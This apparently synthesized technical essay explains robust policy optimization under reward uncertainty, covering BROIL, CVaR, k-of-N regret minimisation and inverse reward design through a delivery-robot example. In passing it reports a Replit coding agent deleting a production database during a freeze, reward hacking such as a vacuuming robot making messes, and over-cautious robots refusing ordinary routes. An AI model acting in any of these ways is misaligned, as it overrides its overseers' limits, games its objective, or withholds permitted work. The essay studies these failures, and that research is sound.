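# Robust policies under reward uncertainty and human intuitions about safe behaviour

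## Reward uncertainty and the concern about robust policies

Many AI systems, including robots, choose their actions using a reward function supplied by a designer. The function assigns a number to each situation or action, and the system searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Reward uncertainty means that nobody knows for sure which reward function matches what people want. One response is to look for a robust policy, meaning behaviour that does acceptably under many possible reward functions, including unfavourable ones, rather than excellently under one guess and perhaps disastrously if that guess is wrong.

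In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) proposed a method of this kind, called BROIL, for systems that learn a task by watching a person do it. BROIL balances a policy's average score against its score in the worst cases. In their broader impact statement, they warned that BROIL does not guarantee safety. It makes a policy robust to the system's uncertainty about a reward function that the system itself learned, so the policy "may not always conform to a human's intuition" about safe or robust behaviour.

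They gave no example there, but the reasoning is easy to fill in. A policy is robust relative to a set of candidate reward functions stored in a computer. A person watching the policy knows nothing about that set and judges by what they know about streets and machines. Their judgment may match the policy's robustness most of the time, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

### Policies, rewards and beliefs

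Researchers usually model such problems as a Markov decision process. It consists of states (the situations the system can be in), actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. The model also has a reward function and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future.

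A policy is a rule that specifies what the system does in each state. It may specify only probabilities, such as turning left with probability 0.7 and right otherwise. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward at the first step and r₂ the reward at the second. With a single known reward function, the task is to find the policy with the highest return.

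Reward uncertainty involves several reward hypotheses, each a reward function that may be the one people intend. The technical term "belief" refers to the set of these hypotheses with a probability for each. A policy has a separate return under each hypothesis, so there is no single return to maximise, and the same policy can do very well under one hypothesis and very badly under another.

A delivery robot has to bring a parcel to a house. It can drive straight across a lawn or go round by the pavement, which takes two minutes longer. The robot has two hypotheses about the reward. Under the "hurry" hypothesis, which has probability 0.8, delivering the parcel earns 10 points, each extra minute loses 3, and the grass does not matter. Under the "lawn" hypothesis, which has probability 0.2, delivery also earns 10 points, but each extra minute loses only 2 and driving over the grass loses 18.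 The trip is short enough to ignore discounting.

| Route | Return under "hurry" (0.8) | Return under "lawn" (0.2) | Average over the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lawn | 10 | −8 | 6.4 |
| Round by the pavement | 4 | 6 | 4.4 |

A system that maximises average reward drives over the grass. A robust method gives the −8 reward more weight than its probability.

The 0.2 in the table reflects the robot's uncertainty about whether the owner minds, not how often the owner minds. The owner either minds or does not, and the robot's data do not settle which. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge rather than from chance in the world. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with a die. Which number will come up is a matter of chance, but uncertainty about whether the die is loaded is epistemic, and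 enough rolls would remove it.

An agent can choose the same action for different reasons, as a driving simulation in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) illustrates. A car can reach its target by a short route through a hazardous cell that the training data hardly cover. The unknown is the probability of a crash, not the reward, but the structure is the same. An agent with a risk-averse objective but only a best-guess estimate of that probability drove into the hazard while the data on it were thin. An agent that kept a set of plausible probabilities avoided the short route throughout, at first because it had too little data to rule out a high crash rate and later because the data had established one.

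People seem to treat the two sorts of uncertainty differently as well. Grau-Moya (2022) points out in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* that an agent that maximises its average return acts in a new situation as if the probabilities were known, whereas humans are averse to ambiguity. Machine and human judgement therefore already differ without robust methods, and part of the case for these methods is that they might narrow the gap.

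### Why a system is unsure of its reward

Brown (2025), in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, writes that specifying a reward function by hand is error-prone even for experts in the task, and that the human data that could replace it, such as demonstrations and preferences, are ambiguous and noisy. Each problem leaves hypotheses about the reward open in a different way.

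Demonstrations leave the reward function uncertain because they are incomplete. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour, and usually infinitely many would. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world. The person in their demonstration walks to the exit over white cells, which suggests some preference for white over red. But the demonstration never enters the top right corner, where the shortest way out crosses red cells, so it doesn't show whether red is slightly unpleasant or something to avoid however long the detour. The delivery robot may have the same problem. Suppose its recordings show a courier who always went round by the pavement, pushing a heavy trolley that would have sunk into the grass. The recordings don't show whether the courier would have spared the lawn without the trolley.

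A written reward function can also fail by precisely specifying the wrong objective. The stock example, which Brown and colleagues repeat, is a vacuuming robot that earns reward for sucking up dirt and therefore makes messes to clean up. One remedy, inverse reward design, treats the designer's reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted and infers a belief about the intended reward from it, as one would from a demonstration.

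Sometimes an agent cannot observe its reward. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, simulated a robot that waters eight plants. It earns a point for watering a dry plant, loses one for watering a wet plant, and loses a fifth of a point for spilling water on the floor. It does not always observe these rewards, just as a real robot would get no feedback while its owners are away, so it has to extrapolate from the rewards it did observe. This often worked, but in some cases the learned model applied rewards to situations where they did not hold, which led to undesirable behaviour.

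A common way to train a system is to show people two behaviours and ask which is better. When the outcomes are risky, people do not weigh probabilities the way the learning algorithm assumes. According to *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026), an algorithm that ignores this may mistake a person's dislike of risk for a difference in how much they value the outcomes, and so learn a biased reward. The evidence comes from simulated users, and the effect has not yet been tested with real ones. If it is real, it is a problem for robust methods, because their belief about the reward would be biased as well as uncertain.

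### What people expect of safe behaviour

There is no agreed list of what people mean when they call a machine's behaviour safe. Five expectations recur, and some of them conflict.

People expect a machine to avoid unfamiliar hazards. For example, an autonomous car that detects a strange object on the road should slow down or change lanes. But this expectation depends on the stakes. Brown and colleagues note that people would not want a vacuuming robot to be as cautious about an unfamiliar floor pattern.

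People also expect safe behaviour to be predictable. Drawing on the literature and three user studies of their own, Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues (2023) identified six factors behind the feeling of safety in *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction*: predictable and transparent actions, familiarity, trust, comfort, the context of use and a sense of control. Robotics researchers distinguish predictable motion, which follows the path an observer expects, from legible motion, which lets the observer recognise the goal early. In an experiment with a robot named HERB, covered in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), legible motion cut the time people needed to infer the robot's goal by 33%, but they did not feel any safer.

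A third expectation is that the machine will keep to the ways people have shown it, including the parts nobody spelled out. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to clean the kitchen, whose owner assumes it will not mix bleach and ammonia. Some methods build this expectation in directly. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), a paper on agents that defer to a mentor, describes one that maximises reward only as far as the policy stays close to a demonstrated human policy.

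One human intuition about safe behaviour is that a machine should stop when told. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes this central to its January 2026 constitution for them, where being "broadly safe" means not undermining appropriate human oversight. For robots, the same intuition appears as the user's sense of control. In one study by Akalin and colleagues, participants who watched videos of an eldercare robot liked the scenes in which the robot was passive and the user took the initiative.

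A model should also ask when it is unsure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that proposes a new route for network traffic without knowing whether the operator would approve. The right behaviour may be to explain the trade-off and wait for confirmation. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores AI assistants on whether they ask clarifying questions.

People's intuitions about whether a robot is safe depend partly on things other than what it does. In *Robots in the City*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 25 people pairs of still images of Seoul streets and asked which looked safer. Respondents chose the street with a delivery robot over the same street without one in 51% of trials by day and 68% at night. For a humanoid robot, the figures were 19% and 37%. Some felt better with a robot on a dark street, while others worried about an unfamiliar humanoid or a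 malfunction. The sample is very small, but because respondents saw only still images, the robot's policy could not have affected their answers.

### Caution as a testable definition

To build any of this into a system, researchers need something narrower than the five expectations. Mohammedalamen and colleagues start from how people behave in unfamiliar settings. People seek oversight if they can get it, prefer the more certain of two similarly promising options, and prefer situations in which mistakes do less harm. They propose that all three behaviours amount to risk aversion in the face of epistemic uncertainty. On this view, a cautious agent gives extra weight to the unfavourable reward hypotheses that its experience has not ruled out.

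The proposal can be tested by training a system in familiar conditions, moving it to new ones where it receives no reward, and checking whether greater risk aversion makes its behaviour more like what people call cautious. In the researchers' simple tasks, it mostly did. In a simulated drive, for example, the more robust policies went slower and hit fewer obstacles when obstacles appeared on the road, although there had been none there in training. But the researchers judged by eye what counted as cautious, which is reasonable for a simple driving simulation but would not be enough where people disagree about what caution requires.

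Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, who proposed the definition, also saw a problem with it early. In a footnote to the first version of *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), they warned against equating caution with robustness to epistemic uncertainty, since everything depends on the belief. Their experiments support the warning, because more risk aversion did not produce more caution when the reward models were trained on 1% of the data. Steele (2023) raises a philosophical objection in *Reasons and caution in moral deliberation*, arguing that risk aversion as ordinarily understood is not a convincing moral reason for choice, and that caution needs a different account. The definition also leaves out two of the five expectations, since an agent can be highly averse to epistemic risk and still move unpredictably or carry on after someone has told it to stop.

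### Three kinds of mismatch

When people say that a robust policy violates their idea of safe behaviour, they may be reporting any of three quite different faults.

People who judge a robust policy to be dangerous may be right. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 failures of AI agents, includes a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze, when it was not allowed to change anything. The founder learned of the deletion afterwards. Nothing suggests that the agent ran a robust policy, but if it had, a proof of robustness would not have answered the founder's objection to the deletion.

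Alternatively, the policy may be safe and only look odd. Akalin and colleagues mention robots that make people uneasy by approaching them, even though the controller has eliminated every risk of collision. This discomfort may be a good reason to change the robot, but it is not evidence that the robot would have hurt anyone.

The policy may also be so cautious that it is useless. Brown and colleagues illustrate excessive pessimism with a robot that refuses to cross a patch of red flooring because it might be lava, and an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy highway. Anthropic raises the same concern about language models, writing in the same constitution that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe" and that the risk of over-caution is as real as the risk of harm.

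The distinction matters because the fixes conflict. A dangerous policy usually needs a better belief or more caution, and a timid one needs less caution. An odd one may need only a more familiar route or an explanation, with no change to its caution. If the delivery robot takes the pavement and a customer complains that it is slow, making it less cautious is sensible only if crossing the grass really carries no penalty. When a robust policy strikes people as wrong, its designers need to know which of these faults people have found before they change it.

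## How a robust policy is computed

A policy has a separate return under each reward hypothesis, so every robust method needs a criterion that turns those returns into a single number and an algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest number. In a small version of the delivery robot example, all the usual criteria can rank the same route highest even though a careful person would avoid it, so the choice of criterion, which gets most of the attention, may make no difference.

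### Two routes and three hypotheses

The map now consists of cells, some paved and some red. The long way to the house crosses 6 paved cells, while a shortcut crosses 2 paved cells and 1 red one. The courier always takes the long way in the robot's recordings, so the robot has never seen anyone on red ground. Crossing a cell carries a penalty, and the robot has three equally likely hypotheses about the size of these penalties.

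| | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a paved cell | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cost of a red cell | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Return of the long way | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Return of the shortcut | −3 | −12 | −10 |

The robot treats the recordings as no evidence about the penalty for red cells. The long way has the lower total penalty only under H2, but the courier had no real choice of route, because the heavy trolley would have sunk into the red ground.

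A cautious person would keep to the pavement. The courier has used it every day without trouble, and nobody knows what the red ground is.

### The criteria

Write Jᵢ for a policy's return under hypothesis i and pᵢ for the probability of that hypothesis. The simplest criterion is the average return:

Average = Σ pᵢJᵢ

The long way averages (−6 − 6 − 18)/3 = −10, and the shortcut averages (−3 − 12 − 10)/3 = −8.33.

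The worst case, at the other extreme, is the lowest Jᵢ, and a policy that maximises it is called a worst-case or maxmin policy. The worst case is −18 for the long way and −12 for the shortcut. The probabilities of the hypotheses don't affect it, so a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million counts as much as a likely one. If the belief about a cost follows a bell curve, which has no limit, any policy that might incur the cost has no worst case, because its score could be arbitrarily low. Chen and Bowling call worst-case analysis nonsensical for such beliefs in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* (2012).

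Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the two. It is a policy's average return, weighted by probability, over a chosen fraction of the hypotheses, taking those under which the policy does worst. Brown and colleagues write the fraction as 1 − α, so α = 0.95 means the worst 5%, but other authors use α for the fraction itself. For the worst two thirds of the robot's hypotheses, α is 1/3. The long way's two worst returns are −18 and −6, which average −12. The shortcut's are −12 and −10, which average −11.

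Picking out the worst two by eye works for three equally likely hypotheses but not in general, because the cutoff may fall in the middle of one. BROIL uses a formula that works for any belief:

CVaR = max over σ of [σ − (1/(1 − α)) · Σ pᵢ · max(0, σ − Jᵢ)]

Here σ is a threshold. Each hypothesis under which the policy falls short of σ adds a penalty proportional to its probability and to the size of the shortfall. With σ = −6, the long way falls short only under H3, by 12. H3 has probability 1/3, so the sum is 4, and multiplying by 1/(1 − α) = 1.5 gives a penalty of 6. The result is −6 − 6 = −12, as before, and no other σ gives a higher value.

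Value at risk, an older measure from finance, is the return that a policy reaches with a given probability. It does not reflect how bad the returns below that level are, and finding the policy that maximises it is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general algorithm is known. CVaR takes those lower returns into account and can be maximised efficiently.

BROIL's own criterion is a mixture:

Score = λ · Average + (1 − λ) · CVaR

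The designer sets λ between 0, where only CVaR counts, and 1, where only the average counts. Brown and colleagues mix the two because a policy that considers only the worst few hypotheses can become far too timid. The formulas also work with quantities other than the return, such as baseline regret, which is the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same hypothesis.

### Why the robot takes the shortcut

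| Criterion | Long way | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −10 | −8.33 |
| Worst two thirds (CVaR, α = 1/3) | −12 | −11 |
| Worst case | −18 | −12 |

The shortcut does best on all three. It also does best under BROIL's mixture for every λ, because it does better on both parts. A designer who noticed the problem and lowered λ to make the robot more careful would therefore see no change. Choosing between the routes at random would improve the worst case a little further, but the robot would still take the shortcut most of the time.

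H3 is responsible for this. Without it, and with H1 and H2 equally likely, the long way would return −6 for certain, while the shortcut would average −7.5 with a worst case of −12. All three criteria would then favour the long way.

H3 is plausible, and under it red ground is worse than pavement, as the cautious person believes. But H3 also gives pavement a large penalty, and the long way has six cells of it. A robust method guards against every unfavourable hypothesis in the belief, so it guards against a large pavement penalty just as it guards against dangerous red ground. A person does not do this, because they think they already know what pavement is like. The robot also has recordings of people on the pavement, but they show only that someone walked there, not how large the penalty was.

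The same thing happened in the grid world of Brown and colleagues, where the demonstration also contained no red cells. The policy that maximised CVaR took a shortcut through a red cell because some hypotheses penalised white cells heavily and red cells only slightly more.

### What averaging throws away

All three criteria go wrong here, but only the average ignores the uncertainty altogether. It does so because of how a return is calculated.

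For any policy, let u(s, a) be its state-action frequency, the expected number of times that the system takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The return under a reward function R is then

J = Σ u(s, a) · R(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. For the delivery robot, only the type of cell matters. The long way has frequencies of 6 paved and 0 red, and the shortcut has 2 paved and 1 red. Multiplying by the costs under each hypothesis gives the returns in the first table.

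The policy determines u and the hypothesis determines R, so averaging over the hypotheses affects only R:

Σ pᵢJᵢ = Σ u(s, a) · [Σ pᵢRᵢ(s, a)]

The average return is therefore the return under the average reward function. For the robot, the average penalty is 5/3 for a paved cell and 5 for a red one, which again gives returns of −10 and −8.33. A robot that was certain of these two penalties would behave the same way as one that thought the penalty for a red cell might be 1, 4 or 10, or one that thought it might be 4, 5 or 6. Planning on the average uses only the mean of the belief, so a small chance of disaster can be outweighed by a large chance of a modest gain.

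Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) reach the same result for training in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. When λ = 1, each update of their algorithm is identical to an ordinary reinforcement learning update on the mean reward. In one of their test worlds, a robot could cut through grey ground where it had a 5% chance of losing 500 points and a 70% chance of gaining 40 or 50. The average over all possibilities was +5, and when λ was high the robot drove through the grey ground.

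The identity holds only because the hypotheses differ in their rewards but share the same transition probabilities. If the transition probabilities were also uncertain, the identity would fail, because they multiply along a route and the return is therefore not linear in them. Chen and Bowling cite earlier work showing that planning in the average model is then biased, even when the goal is only to maximise the average return.

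### BROIL's linear program

BROIL finds the policy with the highest score by solving a linear program, a problem in which the objective and the constraints are linear in the unknowns. Standard software can solve even large linear programs quickly. The unknowns are the frequencies u(s, a) rather than the policy's action probabilities, because the return depends on products of those probabilities along a route and so is not linear in them.

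Not every set of numbers is a possible set of frequencies, because a robot can't leave a cell more often than it arrives there. So there is one constraint for each state s:

Σ over a of u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ · Σ over s′, a′ of P(s | s′, a′) · u(s′, a′)

The left side is how often the system acts in s, and the right side is how often it reaches s, either by starting there, with probability p₀(s), or by taking some action a′ in some state s′ that leads to s. The frequencies must also be zero or more. Any u that satisfies these constraints belongs to a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability u(s, a) divided by the total of u(s, a′) over all actions a′.

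With one known reward function, that would be the whole program, and textbooks have solved Markov decision processes this way for decades. BROIL adds the threshold σ and, for each hypothesis, a shortfall zᵢ:

maximise λ · Σ pᵢJᵢ + (1 − λ) · [σ − (1/(1 − α)) · Σ pᵢzᵢ]

subject to zᵢ ≥ σ − Jᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every hypothesis, and to the constraints on u.

The formula for CVaR contains max(0, σ − Jᵢ), which is not linear. The two inequalities replace it. Since a larger zᵢ lowers the score, the solver makes each one as small as the inequalities allow, and that smallest value is exactly max(0, σ − Jᵢ). (Anyone who wants to implement the method should be careful with the paper's appendix, which has a plus sign in front of the penalty in its standard-form version. With a plus the solver could raise the score without limit by making the shortfalls larger.)

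The program has one unknown for each state-action pair, one for each hypothesis, and σ. Brown and colleagues solved a grid of 3,600 cells in about two minutes on a laptop. They compare this with a method that takes two hours on a grid of similar size and applies CVaR to randomness in the world rather than to uncertainty about the reward.

A linear program does need a complete list of states and known transition probabilities, which a robot with cameras and motors does not have. The 2021 method of Javed and colleagues, PG-BROIL, keeps the criterion and replaces the solver with trial and error:

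1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Score every recorded run under each hypothesis, which gives an estimate of each Jᵢ.
3. Find σ by trying each of the estimated returns in turn, since the best σ is always one of them.
4. Adjust the policy to make actions more likely if they look good under the weighted hypotheses. Each hypothesis has weight λpᵢ, plus a further (1 − λ)pᵢ/(1 − α) if the policy's return under it is no higher than σ.

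The extra hypotheses need more computing time but no extra runs, which matters for a real robot because runs usually take more resources than computation. The weakness is in the last step, where a small change in the policy can push a hypothesis across the threshold and suddenly change its weight. This is probably why training was sometimes unstable when λ was close to zero.

### k-of-N regret minimisation

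Chen and Bowling asked which criteria have an efficient algorithm. They rank the hypotheses from worst to best for a given policy and describe a criterion by the weight it gives to each position in the ranking. The average weights all positions equally, the worst case puts all the weight on the worst position, and CVaR spreads it evenly from the worst position up to a cutoff. Value at risk puts all the weight on a single position above the worst. Chen and Bowling proved that an efficient approximation exists whenever the weight never increases from a worse position to a better one and changes smoothly enough between positions. This covers the usual criteria except value at risk.

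Their k-of-N criterion draws N reward functions from the belief and scores a policy by its average return under the k where it does worst. If k = N, this is the average over the belief. If k is 1 and N is large, it is close to the worst case. In between, it approximates CVaR over the worst k/N, but with a gradual cutoff, because a reward function counts in proportion to the chance that fewer than k of the other draws are worse for the policy. For example, 1-of-5 and 10-of-50 both concentrate on about the worst fifth, but 10-of-50 has a sharper cutoff.

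The algorithm for finding a good policy under this criterion is a loop:

1. Draw N reward functions from the belief.
2. Compute the current policy's return under each and keep the k worst.
3. Average those k into one reward function.
4. In every state, work out for each action how much more it would have earned under that reward function than the current policy did. This difference is the action's regret (not to be confused with baseline regret). Add it to the action's running total.
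5. Set the new probabilities of the actions in proportion to their positive totals, and repeat.

Suppose the delivery robot starts by taking each route half the time. Its returns are then −4.5 under H1, −9 under H2 and −14 under H3. If a draw contains each hypothesis once and k is 2, the two hypotheses with the lowest returns are H2 and H3. Their average reward function gives −2 for a paved cell and −7 for a red one, so the long way returns −12, the shortcut −11 and the starting policy −11.5. The shortcut has a regret of +0.5 and the long way −0.5, so after one round the robot always takes the shortcut.

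Chen and Bowling treat the loop as a game. An opponent sees the N draws and picks the k that hurt the policy most, while the system acts without knowing which were picked. At equilibrium, each side plays its best strategy against the other, and the system's strategy is the robust policy. The loop uses counterfactual regret minimisation, a technique for large games with hidden information.

The original version covered only tasks with a fixed number of steps. Mohammedalamen and colleagues extended it to tasks that go on indefinitely, such as driving. They showed that the distance from the best possible k-of-N score shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. The guarantee applies to the best policy the loop produces and, in a weaker form, to one picked at random. Their experiments used the last policy, which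 is convenient, but the theorem does not quite cover it.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues also needed a belief to draw from, so they used an ensemble of neural networks trained separately on the same rewards. The networks' predictions agree where there was plenty of data and tend to differ elsewhere. In the early experiments, 100 rounds with up to 20 draws each took 2,000 networks. This version of the method also keeps a separate entry for every state and has to evaluate the policy exactly in every round, so it suits only small worlds.

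Both algorithms assume that the system never observes its reward while it acts. It therefore learns nothing from its past moves about which hypothesis is right, and it can choose its action from the current state alone. A robot that got feedback along the way, say from a homeowner shouting from a window, would need a policy that depended on the feedback so far, and neither algorithm computes one.

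### A robust policy is optimal for a single reward function

A worst-case policy is what an ordinary planner would produce for one particular reward function, even though the linear program and the k-of-N loop look very different from ordinary planning. The proof uses only the linearity of the return.

Choose a weight wᵢ for each hypothesis, zero or more, so that the weights add up to one. Let R(w) be the weighted average of the hypotheses, Σ wᵢRᵢ. Since the return is linear in the reward, the return of a policy π under R(w) is Σ wᵢJᵢ(π). A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest term, and it equals the lowest term when that term has all the weight. A policy's worst case over the hypotheses is therefore also its worst case over all possible weights:

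min over i of Jᵢ(π) = min over w of J(π, R(w))

Finding a worst-case policy is now a game in which one player chooses π, the other chooses w, and the first wants a high return and the second a low one. The return is linear in the frequencies u and linear in the weights w. Both players also choose from convex sets, meaning that any blend of two permitted choices is itself permitted. (For the first player, this requires policies that can act at random.) Under these conditions von Neumann's minimax theorem applies, and the order of play makes no difference:

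max over π of min over w of J(π, R(w)) = min over w of max over π of J(π, R(w))

Let v be this common value, π* the worst-case policy, and w* the weights that achieve the minimum on the right. Under R(w*), π* earns at least v, because v is its return under the weights that are worst for it. It also earns at most v, because v is the highest return any policy can earn under R(w*). So π* earns exactly v, and no policy does better under R(w*). In game theory, such a policy is called a best response to R(w*).

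Robustness therefore adds no new kind of behaviour. A worst-case method will make a robot slow down near a stranger's dog only if slowing down is optimal under some blend of the robot's hypotheses. Someone who watched only the robot's movements could not tell whether it was uncertain and pessimistic or certain that the reward was R(w*).

The weights w* are also not anyone's beliefs. They come from solving the game, so they depend on the available routes as well as the hypotheses. Opening a third route to the house may change the weights, and therefore how bad the robot considers red ground compared with pavement, even though nobody has learned anything about either.

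Several policies may tie for the highest return under R(w*), and some of them may have a poor worst case, so maximizing return under R(w*) does not guarantee a robust policy. This is why a robust policy sometimes has to choose its actions at random.

For CVaR the derivation is the same except that the second player can't give hypothesis i more weight than pᵢ/(1 − α). The player puts as much weight as allowed on the hypothesis that is worst for the policy, then on the next worst, and so on until the weights add up to one. If α is 0, each weight must equal its hypothesis's probability, so the result is the average. As α approaches 1, these limits stop mattering and the result is the worst case. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same identity for risk under a known reward, where the second player changes the probabilities of a policy's possible runs instead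 of the probabilities of reward hypotheses.

BROIL mixes the two sets of weights, giving hypothesis i a weight of λpᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ. As long as λ is above zero, every hypothesis has some influence, including the optimistic ones that pure CVaR would ignore.

### Worst-case methods before and after BROIL

Syed and Schapire used this game before BROIL, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), to improve on an algorithm by Abbeel and Ng. That algorithm learned from an expert by matching how much of each feature, such as distance driven or collisions, the expert's behaviour collected, so its policy was only about as good as the expert. In Syed and Schapire's game, an apprentice chooses a policy, an opponent chooses how much each feature is worth, and the score is the apprentice's margin over the expert. If the designer knows which features are good and which are bad, the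 apprentice can do much better than the expert.

By the minimax theorem, the margin over the expert is never negative, since a planner given the opponent's reward function can do at least as well as the expert. The algorithm follows the theorem closely. It keeps a weight for each feature, plans for the weighted reward with an ordinary planner, lowers the weights of the features on which the apprentice did well, and repeats. The final policy is one of the resulting policies, chosen at random and followed throughout. Leaving out the comparison with the expert gives a policy that maximizes worst-case reward.

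Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, kept the opponent but let it choose only reward functions under which the expert's behaviour comes within a margin ε of the best possible. They use an example with two routes to compare this method with apprenticeship learning. The expert takes the top route, which earns 100 under one reward function and 70 under another, while the bottom route earns 90 under both. Apprenticeship learning, as they describe it, returns the top route, because the bottom one would do worse than the expert under the first function. With ε at 25, both functions are consistent with the expert, so the worst-case policy takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90 instead of 70.

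The delivery robot's case is similar, and it shows why leaving the demonstrated route can look sensible in one example and reckless in another. Huang and colleagues' example has no unfamiliar ground, only two numbers for each route. In their experiments with terrain that the expert had never crossed, the worst-case policy did avoid it. With ε below 3, the restriction on the opponent would also keep the delivery robot on the pavement. It would rule out H1 and H3, under which the long way falls short of the shortcut by 3 and 8 respectively, and leave only H2. But this assumes that the courier chose the route freely, which wasn't the case because of the trolley.

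Neither method uses probabilities. Brown and colleagues objected that such an opponent may pick a reward function that the demonstrations make very unlikely or even contradict. To avoid this, BROIL weights each hypothesis by its probability and limits the pessimism with α and λ.

Work on the pure worst case has continued, now with much larger sets of reward functions. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a reference policy that people already trust. Their opponent may choose any reward function whose correlation with the proxy is r, measured on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. That set is infinite, but the opponent's best move has an exact formula, and substituting it gives an objective with no opponent left in it:

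r · E − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E²)

E is the policy's return under the proxy, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and χ² measures how far the policy's state-action frequencies are from the reference policy's. The second term, which penalises deviation from the reference policy, is zero when the proxy is perfect (r = 1) and grows as the correlation weakens.

If the delivery robot takes the courier's behaviour as its reference policy, every reward function in this set gives that behaviour the same return, so the opponent cannot penalise the whole long way as H3 does. The set does not constrain the rewards of states and actions that the reference policy never visits, so the opponent can make them arbitrarily low. The robot would therefore never cross the red cell, however long the detour. It maximises the same worst-case criterion as the robot with H1, H2 and H3, which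 does cross red ground, but over a different set of reward functions.

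## Harms that the belief leaves out

A worst-case policy is the best response to some blend of the reward hypotheses, so the belief limits what pessimism can achieve. Suppose policy A has a higher return than policy B under every hypothesis. Then A has a higher average, and also a higher worst case, because B does even worse under the hypothesis that is worst for A. The same reasoning covers CVaR, BROIL's mixture and the k-of-N criterion. Each scores a policy by its lowest weighted average return over a permitted set of weights, and the weights that minimise A's score would give B a lower score still.

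A harm cannot affect the policy unless at least one hypothesis penalises it. The settings α, λ, k and N change how much each hypothesis counts, but they don't add new hypotheses.

The first half of this argument does not apply to some criteria. If a criterion subtracts a penalty for disagreement between hypotheses, a policy that returns 1 under one hypothesis and 10 under another can rank below a policy that returns 0 under both. The same can happen when the system picks the worst hypothesis separately at every step instead of once for the whole route. But these criteria react only to differences between the hypotheses, so they also do not count a harm that no hypothesis penalises.

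### The delivery robot without H2

H2 is the only hypothesis in the delivery robot's belief under which red ground is much worse than pavement. Without it, and with H1 and H3 equally likely, the returns are:

| | H1 | H3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | −6 | −18 | −12 | −18 |
| Shortcut | −3 | −10 | −6.5 | −10 |
| Shortcut compared with the courier | +3 | +8 | +5.5 | +3 |

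The shortcut does best in every column. The last row gives its baseline regret, where a positive number means that the robot does better than the courier, who always took the long way. Under the hypotheses in the belief, the shortcut never does worse than the courier. If the belief had included H2, under which the shortcut scores 6 less than the courier, this comparison would have given a pessimistic robot a reason to stay on the pavement.

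No setting can help, because the shortcut replaces four paved cells with one red cell, so the long way is better only if the penalty for a red cell is more than four times the penalty for a paved one. The two penalties are equal under H1, and the red one is a third larger under H3, so no blend of H1 and H3 comes close to a factor of four. Under H2, the red penalty is ten times the paved one.

A missing hypothesis is different from an improbable one, which a pure worst-case criterion still counts in full.

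Designers can easily check for this by taking a behaviour that people would regard as careful and computing its return under each hypothesis. If some other policy has a higher return under every hypothesis, adjusting the degree of pessimism will not help, and the belief itself needs to change.

### Inferring what the designer meant

H2 could come from the reward function that a designer wrote by hand, even if that function doesn't assign a sensible reward to red ground.

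*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target while preferring dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into some. The paper proposes that the robot treat the written function as evidence about the intended one. Alice wrote the function with a particular training environment in mind, so it is good evidence of how she wanted the robot to behave there, but much weaker evidence about places unlike that environment.

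To make this exact, they describe a reward function as a list of weights, one for each feature, such as a type of terrain. Write v for the weights that the designer wrote and w for the weights that the designer intended. Let φⱼ(v) be the average amount of feature j that the robot collects in the training environment when it plans with v. The likelihood is

P(v | w) ∝ exp(β · Σ wⱼ φⱼ(v))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The sum is the intended reward that the robot earns in training when it follows the written function. A designer is therefore more likely to write functions that lead to good behaviour in training. The number β expresses how good the designer is at this. At β = 0 the written function carries no information, and at a very high β the designer almost always writes one of the best.

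Bayes' rule turns the likelihood into a belief:

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · Σ wⱼ φⱼ(v)) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before anyone looks at the written function. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every function the designer could have written. Without Z(w), a w that gave high rewards to all behaviour would get too high a probability.

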